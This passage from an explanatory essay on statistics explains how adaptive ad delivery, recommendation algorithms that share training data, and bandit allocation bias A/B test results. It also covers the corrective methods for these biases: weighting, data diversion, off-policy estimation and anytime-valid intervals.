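Here *a* is the system's average performance relative to the one-ad group, and *b* is the trend in that performance over the period. The system earned 36.8% more revenue and produced 1.1% fewer installs than the one-ad group, and *b* was not significantly different from zero for either measure.

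The system's decisions did change, though. For 315 search terms that named a brand, the brand itself advertised on some days and not on others, and the system showed more ads on the days when it did. The researchers could measure this change directly because they had a record of each decision. Relative performance can therefore hold steady while a system's behavior changes, so a flat trend in results doesn't show that the learned objective stayed the same.

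The trend test was also limited. The system had gone live in November, so the 22 days left out its start-up period. A straight line can miss a dip followed by a recovery. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan caution that advertisers may need longer than 22 days to adjust their bids and budgets.

They also report that the best fixed number of ads was three in an earlier 66-day experiment and five during the deployment, and take this as evidence that the best choice changes over time. But chance could easily explain the switch, because in each period the scores for three and five ads differed by only about one standard error, the typical size of random variation in such a difference.

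The earlier experiment provides better evidence that users change. On a typical day, about 5% of people in the one-ad group searched the store. The fitted trend puts the six-ad group about 0.08 percentage points lower at the start and 0.14 points lower at the end. A short test would have understated the harm, and the score leaves it out. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan had no data on long-term customer value, so they based the 0.01 on the short-term trade-off between revenue and installs. The loss of users was a side effect of showing more ads, not a change the system made because it raised the score.

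### Why a valid result can fail at launch

Braun and Schwartz accept A/B tests for choosing an ad on the same platform only if the algorithm and the settings stay the same between test and launch. Zhang sets a similar condition in the master's thesis *Leveraging Facebook for Behavioral Insights* (2024). Zhang ran five Facebook A/B tests of ads for magazine articles, each in two versions, one set to optimize for clicks and the other for views or reach. The two versions reached different mixes of ages, genders and states.

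Burtch and colleagues recommend the reach objective for comparing content, but the landscaper would probably launch the winning ad with the goal of getting inquiries. The system would then use a different prediction to pick viewers, and the ad that did better among a broad audience might do worse among likely buyers.

Even with identical settings, the launch may start a new learning phase. The winning ad no longer shares the audience with the losing one, and a larger budget may reach people the test didn't. The platform may also have updated its model. Over longer periods, the change can be large. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on 2019 campaigns to predict ad effects. It was noticeably less accurate for 2020 campaigns, although the pandemic may have changed buyers as much as Meta changed its system.

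Some failures go unnoticed. In the early-luck example, the landscaper launches the water ad and gets the same 4.9% click rate she saw in the test. This seems to confirm the result, and she never finds out that the beauty ad could have reached 5.9%.

### Freezing, rerunning and keeping records

A platform could freeze its model during a test so that the same predictions apply throughout. An advertiser can freeze only the campaign's settings. A frozen model would still send the two ads to different people, so the comparison would be more stable but still unbalanced. The result would also apply only to that version of the model, so a platform that launched the ad with a newer one would need another test.

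Running several copies of a test at once shows how much the result depends on early luck. If one copy in seven picks the wrong ad, as in the example, a majority of three independent copies would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But the copies may not be fully independent, because Meta keeps some of what it learns at the account level. Repeating the test months later checks for drift.

A long-term holdout keeps some users on the old version, or without the ad, after launch. The app store's fixed groups served as a holdout. Without them, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan could not have distinguished a decline in the system's performance from a slow week for the whole store. The groups reduced revenue per user by about 2% compared with using the adaptive system alone. An advertiser can keep running the losing ad for a small random share of the audience to check whether the winner is still ahead,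 though the result only applies to the ads as the platform delivers them.

The easiest precaution is for platforms to log every model version and the dates it was in use. Analysts could then split a test at each change and see whether the winner depended on the version. Meta's developer page lists a field for the time of an advertiser's last significant edit, but none for the version of Meta's model. Bagchi and colleagues note the same imbalance in research, where Guess and colleagues registered their experiment in advance but platforms don't register significant changes to their algorithms.

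## When the algorithms being compared learn from the same data

Platforms run A/B tests on their own algorithms as well as on advertisers' ads. A video app might give a new recommendation algorithm to a random half of its users and leave the other half with the old one. Such a test can avoid the unequal audiences of an ad test, because everyone in each half gets recommendations from the assigned algorithm and the app can count everyone's responses. But both algorithms usually keep training during the test on a shared log of what all the users watched or skipped. Each algorithm's results therefore depend partly on data that the other one produced.

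### The global treatment effect

The app wants to know what would happen if it launched the new algorithm for everyone. The answer is the global treatment effect:

*global treatment effect = average outcome if everyone had the new algorithm − average outcome if everyone had the old one*

Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, defines it by imagining two histories that start from the same trained model. In one, everyone gets the new algorithm, which retrains only on responses to its own recommendations. In the other, everyone gets the old algorithm, which does likewise. An A/B test shows neither history, because both algorithms train on a mixture of the two kinds of data. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, break the resulting error into two gaps:

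*error = (new algorithm's result in the test − its result at full launch) − (old algorithm's result in the test − its result at full launch)*

Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the error "symbiosis bias" when it comes from shared training data (*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, 2025). Zheng and Zhao's formula also covers other causes. For example, video creators may adapt to a new algorithm only once it reaches many viewers.

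### Benefiting from another algorithm's discoveries

A recommendation algorithm has to balance exploration (trying options it has little data on) against exploitation (choosing the option with the best record). Suppose a home-services app recommends one of two gardening firms to each customer. Maple satisfies 50% of its customers and Cedar satisfies 70%, but the app starts without these figures. A greedy algorithm tries each firm once and then always recommends the one with the better record. An exploring algorithm does the same for 90% of customers and picks a firm at random for the other 10%.

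On its own, the greedy algorithm can get stuck recommending Maple. There is a 15% chance (50% × 30%) that Maple's first customer is happy and Cedar's is not. Cedar's observed satisfaction rate is then zero, and Maple's can never fall that low, so the algorithm never recommends Cedar again. Its long-run satisfaction rate therefore averages at most 67% (85% × 70% + 15% × 50%). The exploring algorithm eventually collects enough data to favor Cedar. It then sends 95% of customers to Cedar and 5% to Maple, for a satisfaction rate of 69%.

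| | Long-run rate when it serves everyone | Long-run rate in a test with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | At most 67% | 70% |
| Exploring algorithm | 69% | 69% |

In the test, the exploring algorithm's random picks show that Cedar is better, and the greedy algorithm uses this information without sending anyone to Maple to learn it. The greedy algorithm wins by 1 point. If the app then launches the greedy algorithm for everyone, satisfaction will be at least 2 points lower than with the exploring algorithm.

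Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, found the same pattern in a simulation with 11 items whose click rates ranged from 5% to 15%. When the algorithms pooled their data, the greedy ones did very well, and one that sometimes picked at random did worst. When each learned only from its own data, the one with random picks came second to Thompson sampling, which picks each option about as often as the data suggest it is the best. Jeunen kept the simulation deliberately simple, with millions of observations for so few items, so it shows that the ranking can change but not how often this happens on real platforms.

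Jeunen explains that platforms pool data anyway because a single log is simpler to maintain and large models need a lot of training data. Companies may also care more about improving their results than about measuring each improvement exactly.

### When the test picks the wrong algorithm

If a platform only has to choose between two algorithms, an error in the size of the difference matters less than an error in its sign. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) worked out when the sign changes in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, as in the gardening example. The usual measure of their performance is regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time.

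A greedy algorithm running alone has an expected regret that grows in proportion to the number of users. Li and colleagues proved that when it shares data with either of two standard exploring algorithms, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs. The exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing because it continues to try inferior options. In a long enough test, the greedy algorithm is therefore expected to have the lower regret, even though it would perform much worse than the exploring algorithm at full launch.

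In the opposite case, where one algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the test still ranks the two correctly on average, since sharing data doesn't stop that algorithm from making unnecessary trials. Li and colleagues proved this for two families of exploring algorithms. In their simulations, the order also held for versions of Thompson sampling that started with more or less accurate beliefs. However, single tests picked the winner less reliably, probably because the shared data helped correct the worse starting beliefs.

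An experimenter often doesn't know why one algorithm is worse, so Li and colleagues suggest a warning sign. Platforms commonly increase a new algorithm's share of users in steps. If the average result across all users falls as the apparent winner serves more of them, the winner may have been relying on the other algorithm's exploration. In a simulation with two options that succeeded 80% and 20% of the time, the warning appeared only when the greedy algorithm served about 96% of users, so a platform that stopped at an even split would have missed it.

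If the gardening app launches the greedy algorithm but keeps the exploring one for 1% of customers as a long-term holdout, that 1% will keep supplying data on both firms. The greedy algorithm will therefore continue to look better for as long as the holdout lasts.

Zheng and Zhao, of the gaming company Roblox, argue that these tests usually favor the old algorithm because it serves most users and produces most of the data. They report that changes to a ranking algorithm brought small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests but a positive one after launch. They give no figures, and the thumbnail result may have come from creators updating their images. The bandit results suggest a narrower rule: tests tend to understate a new algorithm's performance if it explores more than the old one and overstate it if it explores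 less.

Li and colleagues' proofs assume that all users have the same preferences. The more a system personalizes its recommendations, the less one user's data affects another's recommendations, and the smaller the bias should be. Li and colleagues suspect that no experimental procedure can rank every possible pair of algorithms correctly, but have not proved it.

### Evidence from a large recommender system

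Brennan and colleagues first studied symbiosis bias in a simulated community of 100 users and 1,000 items, with ten new items released in each of 100 periods. They compared four algorithms. One had full information about every user's tastes, one recommended at random, and two relied on similarities between items or between users. They could run each algorithm for the whole community, so they knew how often users would accept its recommendations at full launch. Ordinary A/B tests with shared data were usually biased, and in the worst cases they overstated an algorithm's acceptance rate by nearly a factor of ten.

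The field evidence comes from an experiment on a recommender system with millions of users. The platform randomly assigned whole countries to the old algorithm or to a new one that recommended more recently published content. If data from the new algorithm affected the old one, the effect should have been largest in old-algorithm countries whose users like the same content as users in new-algorithm countries. Brennan and colleagues found this pattern. Old-algorithm countries with more of this overlap in tastes engaged more with recent content during the experiment, relative to before, while overlap made almost no difference among new-algorithm countries.

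The asymmetry fits the idea that the old algorithm was using the new one's discoveries. But the platform didn't randomize how much countries overlapped, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof. People in similar countries may also share links with each other, which would spread recent content without any shared training data. The analysis doesn't estimate how much the bias changed the measured effect of the new algorithm.

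### Designs that separate the algorithms

Brennan and colleagues compare three ways to limit what each algorithm learns from the other:

- A cluster-randomized test assigns whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to one algorithm. The algorithms still share a log, but most of the data relevant to a user comes from people with the same algorithm.
- A data-diverted test assigns individual users and trains each algorithm only on its own users' data.
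- A user-corpus co-diverted test splits the items as well as the users. People with the new algorithm see only items assigned to it, and likewise for the old one.

Their mathematical model treats a user's outcome as a sum:

*outcome = algorithm's base performance + benefit from the size of the catalog + benefit from other users' data*

The data benefit depends on which algorithm the user has and which one generated the data. In an example with invented figures, the new algorithm explores more, so a full set of its data is worth 10 points to either algorithm, while a full set of the old algorithm's data is worth 4. The full catalog is worth 2 points more to the new algorithm than to the old one, and their base performance is equal. The example also assumes that, in the cluster-randomized test, 80% of what an algorithm learns about a user comes from the user's own cluster. With an even split,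 the model gives the following results.

| | Difference in data benefit | Difference in catalog benefit | Lead of the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch of each | 10 − 4 = 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Ordinary A/B test | 7 − 7 = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cluster-randomized | 9.4 − 4.6 = 4.8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Data-diverted | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Co-diverted | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1 | 4 |

Clustering does best here because the users divide neatly into groups. In Brennan and colleagues' main simulation, all three designs reduced the bias, but co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least. The best design therefore depends on the algorithms and on how neatly users divide into groups.

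Assigning clusters rather than individuals makes the result less precise because there are fewer independent units to compare. If everyone in a cluster behaved alike, clusters of 10,000 people would make the random error 100 times as large. The increase is smaller when people within a cluster differ.

A data-diverted test leaves each algorithm with less data than it would have at launch, and the loss may hurt one more than the other. The problem is worse with an uneven split. If only 5% of users have the new algorithm, it trains on 5% of the data and the old one trains on 95%. A platform can fix the imbalance by comparing two groups of 5% and leaving everyone else out of the analysis, but then both algorithms have little data. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (2023) proposes a two-phase test in which the algorithms share data in the first phase and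 use separate data in the second. The first phase gives a low estimate of the exploring algorithm's benefit, and the second gives a high one.

Co-diversion is useful for testing an algorithm that is meant to change the catalog itself. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, used it on a short-video platform to test a system that reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. An ordinary A/B test couldn't show whether this helped more videos succeed, because both groups of users would draw on the same videos. Su and colleagues therefore split the catalog too, giving each algorithm equal percentages of users and videos, such as 5% of each, because 5% of users would barely affect a full catalog. They argue that this keeps the effect consistent with a full launch. Under the new system, 48% more videos went on to receive over 10,000 positive responses within three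 months.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured how much a smaller catalog reduces viewing on a platform run by Snap. They gave every group the same algorithm, so any difference had to come from the design. One group, made up of 10% of viewers, got new and unfamiliar posts from 70% of creators, while another group of the same size got them from only 10% of creators. With fewer creators, viewers spent 12.3% less time on these posts and finished 19.0% fewer stories. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the drops were 29.8% and 41.8%. The effect on the whole feed was much smaller, partly because viewers spent slightly more time on established content.

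In a real comparison, both algorithms would have the smaller catalog, so most of the loss would cancel out. But the result would describe a platform with poorer recommendations than the one where the new algorithm will launch. Shen and colleagues fitted a formula to their results and calculated that each algorithm would need 47% of viewers and creators to keep the loss of viewing time below 5%. The platform could then run only one such test at a time. For finished stories, no split into two groups would meet the same limit. These thresholds are approximate because the formula is based on a single comparison and underestimated the loss in the 2% group.

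### Weighted training

Si proposes keeping all the data but giving each algorithm more of the kind it would have produced itself. The method trains a separate copy of the platform's prediction model for each algorithm, plus a classifier. From the features of a user and a recommended item, the classifier predicts the probability that the example came from the new algorithm. The weights are:

*weight in the new algorithm's training = predicted probability ÷ share of users with the new algorithm*

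*weight in the old algorithm's training = (1 − predicted probability) ÷ share of users with the old algorithm*

Suppose the platform splits users evenly and 60% of the examples with long videos come from the new algorithm. Each of the long-video examples then gets a weight of 1.2 (0.6 ÷ 0.5) in the new algorithm's training and 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5) in the old one's. In the gardening example, once the greedy algorithm is stuck on Maple, all new examples of Cedar come from the exploring algorithm. They get a weight of zero in the greedy algorithm's training, so it no longer benefits from them.

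Si proves that if the probabilities are correct, each weighted dataset has the same distribution as the data that the algorithm produced during the test. Of all weights with this property, these vary the least, so they make the most efficient use of the data. The basic version assumes that the choice of algorithm affects a user's response only through the item it recommends.

Si tested the method in a simulated video app with 1.28 million users per test. The app ranked videos by a weighted sum of two predictions, the chance that a user would finish the video and how long they would watch. One algorithm gave the chance of finishing a weight of 10 and the other gave it a weight of 9, which affected how many short videos they recommended. The table shows the results of 100 repeated tests for the difference in the share of short videos, in percentage points. The last column comes from separate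 tests of two identical algorithms, in which a standard significance test should report a difference about 5% of the time.

| Training method | Average error, even split | Spread between tests, even split | Average error, 20% with the new algorithm | False alarms with identical algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4% |
| No retraining during the test | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 6% |
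| Own data only | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 94% |
| Weighted | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 45% |

Weighting had the smallest average error, even when the split was uneven. Freezing the models left an error of more than 1 point, because a frozen model can't show how each algorithm would change as it learned from its own data. But weighting produced far too many false alarms on this measure, and training on separate data produced even more. The standard error formula accounts for differences between users but not for chance differences between two separately trained models. For the other two measures, finishing rate and watch time, weighting had a false-alarm rate of 9% to 11%.

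Brennan and colleagues object that the probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice. Si replies that rough estimates are enough, and in the simulation the classifier was only slightly better than guessing. But the simulated videos had only ten features and a label for length, while real systems can have billions of features. Training two large models for every test would also be expensive.

### A live test in ad bidding

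Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, directly compared shared and separate training data in a field test at Dable, a company that bids for ad space in mobile apps on behalf of advertisers. Dable's models choose an ad and a price for each available space, and they get data on how a user responds only if the bid wins. A new model that trains on a shared log may therefore learn from ads it would not have chosen and auctions it would not have won. Oh and colleagues propose a filter that removes the old model's examples when the new model would have ranked the ad much lower or bid much less.

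The test covered one advertiser on one ad exchange. For two days, the new model handled all the traffic and trained on its own data. Oh and colleagues then froze it as a reference. For the next two days, it split the traffic evenly with the old model, which produced a mixed log. Finally, they trained four versions of the new model on different parts of that log and ran them alongside the reference for three days. They judged the version closest to the reference to be the best, even if another had cheaper clicks.

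| Training data | Cost per click (local currency) | 95% interval | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 | 1.19% |
| All shared data | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 | 3.13% |
| Own data only | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 | 2.58% |
| Shared data, filtered by price | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 | 1.97% |
| Shared data, filtered by price and ad ranking | 24.94 | 10.78 to 131.49 | 0.79% |

Every interval overlaps the reference's, so the estimates only tentatively suggest that shared data made the new model's clicks look half as expensive as they would be at full launch, and that filtering removed most of the error. The version trained only on its own data was nearly as far off as the one trained on all the shared data, so something other than the old model's data must explain much of the gap, such as a smaller training set, different days of data or chance.

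In Oh and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, using separate data cut the error by about seven-eighths. A clearer field test would train all versions on data from the same days and give the reference as much data as the version trained on shared data. It would also need many more advertisers to show how often sharing data changes which model wins.

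## What adaptive allocation does to averages and confidence intervals

Most of the tests described so far fixed each option's share of users in advance. A company can instead use a bandit algorithm, which sends more users to whichever option has done better so far. Suppose the landscaper tests two headlines on 2,000 visitors to their own website. An even split would show the worse headline to 1,000 people, while a bandit might show it to only 200.

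Adaptive allocation biases simple averages even if every user is alike. This differs from the problem on ad platforms, where comparing two ads is misleading because they reach different people.

### Three visitors and a biased average

Suppose headlines A and B each succeed with half of all visitors. The website shows each headline once, then shows the third visitor the one that did better, or picks one at random with equal probability if they tied. The first two visits have four equally likely outcomes.

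| First result for A | First result for B | Chance that A gets the third visitor | Expected final average for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 50% | 0.875 |
| Success | Failure | 100% | 0.75 |
| Failure | Success | 0% | 0 |
| Failure | Failure | 50% | 0.125 |

In the top row, A starts with an average of 1. If A gets the third visitor, its average stays at 1 or falls to 0.5, so its expected average is 0.75. If it doesn't, its average stays at 1. The coin toss makes these two cases equally likely, so the expected average for the row is 0.875. The mean of the four rows is 0.4375, although A's true success rate is 0.5. The same is true for B.

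The third visit is more likely to correct good luck than bad luck. After a success, A gets another visitor three times in four, so its expected average falls from 1 to about 0.81. After a failure, A gets another visitor only one time in four, so most unlucky starts go uncorrected and its expected average rises from 0 to just 0.06.

The bias appears when each website calculates its own average, even though no data are missing, because a website that dropped A after one failure counts as much as one that tried it twice. If 1,000 websites ran this test and pooled their results, A would have about 1,500 visitors and 750 successes, a success rate of 50%. The landscaper has only one website, so pooling isn't an option.

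For a headline with any success rate *p*, the same four cases give a bias of −*p*(1 − *p*)/4. The biases cancel when two equally good headlines are compared, but may not when one is better. If the true rates are 50% and 10%, the expected estimate of the gap is 36 points instead of 40. If they are 90% and 50%, it is 44 points.

### When the bias appears

The direction of the bias is general. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that every option's expected sample average is at or below its true mean, after any fixed number of trials, if the allocation rule meets two conditions:

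- If the rule would pick an option with a given record, it would also pick that option with a higher average from the same number of trials, all else equal.
- When the rule passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks.

With only two options, the first condition is enough. The bias is zero only if the number of times the rule picks an option doesn't depend on that option's results, as in an ordinary test with a fixed split.

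Most common bandit algorithms meet both conditions, including the greedy algorithm from the gardening example, versions of it that sometimes pick at random, and Thompson sampling. An auditor who runs more tests wherever an AI model has failed most would understate each failure rate for the same reason.

The bias is largest when a few results can decide whether an option gets tried again. In a simulation by Nie and colleagues with three options, an algorithm that gives a bonus to options it has tried less soon found the best one and kept using it, so the bias in that option's average shrank toward zero. Under the greedy algorithm, the bias persisted because some runs kept choosing a worse option.

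### Inverse-probability weighting

Analysts can remove this bias if they know each user's assignment probability, the chance that the user would get a given option at that moment. They divide each response by that probability:

*estimated rate for an option = sum of (response ÷ assignment probability) for users who got the option ÷ number of all users in the test*

A visitor who had a 10% chance of seeing a headline and saw it counts as ten visitors, to represent the nine others who had the same chance but saw something else.

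Suppose the true inquiry rate for the water headline is 5%. The website shows it to half of the first 1,000 visitors, then to 90% of the next 1,000 if it is ahead or 10% if it is behind. The table compares an unlucky start with an equally lucky one. In both cases, exactly 5% of the visitors shown the headline in the second 1,000 inquire.

| | Unlucky start | Lucky start | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
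| First half: saw it, then inquired | 500, 20 | 500, 30 | |
| Assignment probability in second half | 10% | 90% | |
| Second half: saw it, then inquired | 100, 5 | 900, 45 | |
| Simple average | 4.17% | 5.36% | 4.76% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The weighted estimate for the unlucky start is (20 ÷ 0.5 + 5 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 2,000, or 4.5%. This estimate still reflects the bad luck in that run, but weighting gives the second half its full weight, so that good and bad starts balance out over many runs.

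Weighting also corrects for changes over time. Suppose the two headlines are equally good, but a drought raises the inquiry rate for both from 2% in the first half to 4% in the second. If the water headline gets 90% of the second half, its simple average is 3.3% and the beauty headline's is 2.3%, because a larger share of the water headline's visitors came during the drought. Weighting gives 3% for both.

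The website has to save the probability each time it picks the headline, because the probability changes as results come in. The headline's overall share of visitors can't be used instead. In the unlucky run that share is 30%, and dividing every response by 30% gives 4.17% again.

The probabilities must also be above zero. In the three-visitor example, if one headline fails and the other succeeds, the failed headline has no chance of being shown to the third visitor, and weighting cannot make up for the missing response. A lender that never approves a certain kind of applicant has the same gap in its data.

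Small assignment probabilities also make the weighted estimate less precise. If the true inquiry rate is 5% and there are 1,000 visitors, the estimate's typical random error is 1 percentage point when the assignment probability is 50%, 2.2 points when it is 10%, and 7.1 points when it is 1%. At 1%, only about ten visitors see the headline. About 61% of such tests would record no inquiries and estimate a rate of zero, while a single inquiry would produce an estimate of 10%.

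A common refinement, augmented weighting, starts from a prediction of the response and applies the weights only to the prediction's errors:

*score for a user who got the option = prediction + (response − prediction) ÷ assignment probability*

Users not assigned to the treatment being evaluated get their predicted response as a score, and the estimate is the average of all users' scores. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows that this estimate is unbiased even if the prediction is bad, as long as the prediction uses only earlier data. A good prediction reduces random error, but not by much when responses are rare. At an assignment probability of 10%, a perfect prediction of the average lowers the variance by under 5% when 5% of users respond, but by 89% when 90% do. *Design-based theory for causal inference from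 adaptive experiments* (2026) still treats inverse-probability weighting as the standard starting point for adaptive data.

### Estimating a policy that never ran

The same records can show how a different rule for choosing options would have performed:

*estimated result of a new rule = average over all users of response × (chance of this choice under the new rule ÷ chance under the rule in use)*

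Suppose the website tosses a coin to choose between the water headline and the beauty headline for each of 2,000 visitors, half of them from towns that limit garden watering. The landscaper can use the results to estimate, without running a new test, the inquiry rate if people from those towns always saw the water headline and everyone else saw the beauty headline. About half the visitors happened to see the headline this new rule would have shown them. Each of them gets a weight of 2 (100% ÷ 50%), and the rest get zero. If 55 of the matching visitors inquired, the new rule's estimated inquiry rate is 55 × 2 ÷ 2,000, or 5.5%.

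*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, by Léon Bottou and colleagues, describes a large test of this idea on Microsoft's Bing search engine. Bing sets a minimum score, called a reserve, that an ad needs to appear above the search results. The researchers wanted to know how different reserves would affect ads, clicks and revenue without running a separate experiment for each.

They multiplied the usual reserves on each page by a random number and recorded it. The numbers averaged 1, and 95% fell between 0.52 and 1.74. Over five weeks they collected data on 22 million pages. To estimate the effect of lowering reserves by about 18%, they gave more weight to pages whose random number was more likely under the lower setting. Their formula gives a page with half the usual reserves a weight of about 3.4, and a page with 1.5 times the usual reserves a weight of about 0.3.

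To check the estimates, a separate test lowered the reserves by about 18% on another set of pages of the same size during the same weeks, and the measured results closely matched. Randomizing the reserves slightly increased the number of prominent ads compared with pages that had no randomization, but it did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

The estimates became much less certain for reserves outside the range that the random numbers had covered. Bottou and colleagues dealt with this by dropping pages with extreme weights, then calculating how far those pages could have moved the answer. If they could have moved it a lot, the experimenter needs wider randomization, and more weeks of the same data won't help much. But more data will help if the estimate is still noisy when the dropped pages could have moved it only a little.

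Bottou and colleagues also greatly widened the range of reserves for which they could estimate clicks accurately from the same pages. Many different reserves lead to the same set of ads on a page, and users respond to the ads rather than the reserves. So each page can be weighted by how likely its whole set of ads was under the proposed setting compared with the actual one. If a set had a 22% chance under the actual setting and 34% under the proposed one, a page showing that set counts about 1.5 times.

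The method assumes that people don't react to the new policy itself. If Bing lowered its reserves permanently, advertisers might change their bids and users might learn to ignore the extra ads, and neither reaction would show up in data from randomized pages.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

An ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below an estimate to 1.96 above it. It contains the true value 95% of the time if the estimate's errors follow a bell curve, as they usually do in a large test with a fixed split. In an adaptive test, the luck that raises or lowers an option's average also affects how many users the option gets, so the errors may not follow a bell curve.

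Hadad and colleagues show this for two identical options that split the first half of the users evenly, after which the leader gets 90% of the second half. Simple averages come out too low. Inverse-probability weighting removes that bias, but the resulting errors don't follow a single bell curve. Each user in the second half adds nine times as much variance to an option's estimate if the option is behind as if it is ahead, because its assignment probability is 10% instead of 90%. The errors therefore follow a narrow bell curve after a lucky start and a wide one after an unlucky start, and this mixture has more extreme values than a single bell curve would. A bigger test doesn't fix this, because early luck still decides which curve applies. The pattern appears even in their simulation with a million users per test.

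Adaptive allocation doesn't always cause this problem. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, consider a test that splits users evenly for a while, then gives most of the rest to the leader. When the two options are equally good, the simple average follows a bell curve in large samples if the even split's share of the test shrinks toward zero as the test grows, but not if the even split covers half the test. The inverse-weighted estimate doesn't follow a bell curve even in the first case. So an analyst can't just pick one of the two estimates and trust its ordinary confidence interval.

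The size of the error depends on the algorithm and the test. In a simulation modeled on a real experiment, *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that an ordinary t-test after Thompson sampling had an inflated false-positive rate of 7.2%. Correcting the test raised the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect from about 2,800 to more than 4,000. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) found that three bandit algorithms all exceeded the test's intended false-positive rate of 2.5% and often had less power than an even split.

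Adaptive allocation can drastically reduce power. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated trial with 116 patients and two treatments. A classic bandit rule called the Gittins index assigned 87.9% of patients to the better treatment, leaving only about 14 on the other. The trial then had a 23.7% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 90% for an even split. In another simulated trial, with 600 patients, a milder design assigned 58.4% to the better treatment and raised power from 74.2% to 85.0%, though part of that gain may come from its more efficient analysis.

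### Weights that restore the bell curve

Hadad and colleagues repair the interval by giving each user's score a second weight, which shrinks when the assignment probability is small:

*estimate = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights*

In the simplest version, the weight is the square root of the assignment probability. A score's variance is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ probability, and weighting the score multiplies its variance by the probability. These effects cancel, so every user adds about the same variance whether the option is ahead or behind. The total variance no longer depends on early luck, and in a large enough test the estimate divided by its standard error follows a bell curve.

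Square-root weights bring back some of the bias. Applied to the earlier table without a prediction, they give 4.3% after the unlucky start and 5.4% after the lucky one, an average of 4.87%. That is closer to 5% than the simple average is, but not as close as the result from plain inverse weighting. The interval is still valid in large samples because it is wider in the unlucky runs, where the estimate is less reliable.

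In simulations with three options and up to 100,000 users, intervals from adaptively weighted estimates contained the true value about as often as they should. Ordinary intervals around simple averages contained it much less often when the options were equal or nearly equal. The adaptive weighting worked even where the worst option got only about 50 users. A second version of the weighting, which discounts low-probability responses more strongly, gave narrower intervals than square-root weights.

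The method needs known assignment probabilities and an end date fixed in advance. The probabilities can fall during the test, but not too quickly. In the simulations, no option's probability could drop below one third of *t*^(−0.7) for the *t*-th user, which is about 0.01% for the last of 100,000. The theory also assumes that users are alike throughout the test. In the drought example, separate square-root weights for the two headlines would give 3.1% and 2.6%, which is a false difference. Hadad and colleagues suggest that weighting the difference between the two headlines' scores directly may be more robust to changes in users over time.

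Averages can also miss effects that matter. An ad might bring in a few large orders and lose many small ones, leaving average spending unchanged. *Kernel Treatment Effects with Adaptively Collected Data* (Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton, 2026) extends the adaptive approach to whole distributions of outcomes. Its test uses the first half of the data to find how the two distributions seem to differ and the second half to check whether the difference is real. The test also requires known probabilities and a limit on how fast they fall.

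If the analyst has the bandit algorithm, a third option is to simulate the experiment, an approach Bibaut and Kallus trace to work from 1990. For yes-or-no responses, a computer can run the algorithm thousands of times for each possible pair of success rates. The analyst then keeps the pairs that often produce results like the ones observed. This method doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation, but the computation grows quickly with the number of options.

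### Intervals that are valid at any time

Experimenters often want to stop a test as soon as the result looks clear. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. Checking a fixed-split test at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

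A confidence sequence remains valid whenever the experimenter checks the results or stops the experiment. It gives one interval for each sample size, and with 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value.

Bibaut and Kallus explain why confidence sequences also handle adaptive allocation. If all users are alike, one headline's responses, in the order they arrive, are independent draws with the same success rate. The bandit controls only how many draws are collected, so an interval that is valid for every possible number of draws is valid for the number actually collected. The analyst doesn't need assignment probabilities, and the method works even for algorithms that never choose at random. It does require knowing in advance some limit on how much responses can vary, which is easy for yes-or-no outcomes.

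The drawback is that these intervals are wider. One standard construction, tuned to be as narrow as possible at the planned end of the test, is still about 55% wider at that point than an ordinary interval, so it needs about 2.4 times as many users to reach the same precision. For a test with a fixed end date and recorded probabilities, adaptive weighting will often be the better choice.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) gives intervals for a policy that never ran. They are valid at any stopping time, even if the system collecting the data keeps changing its own policy. The method again requires the probabilities with which the system made its choices, and the untried policy can't make choices that the running system never makes. According to the related-work survey in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary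 Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), researchers have also developed intervals for the average effect over a period in which the effect changes.

### Bandits built for later analysis

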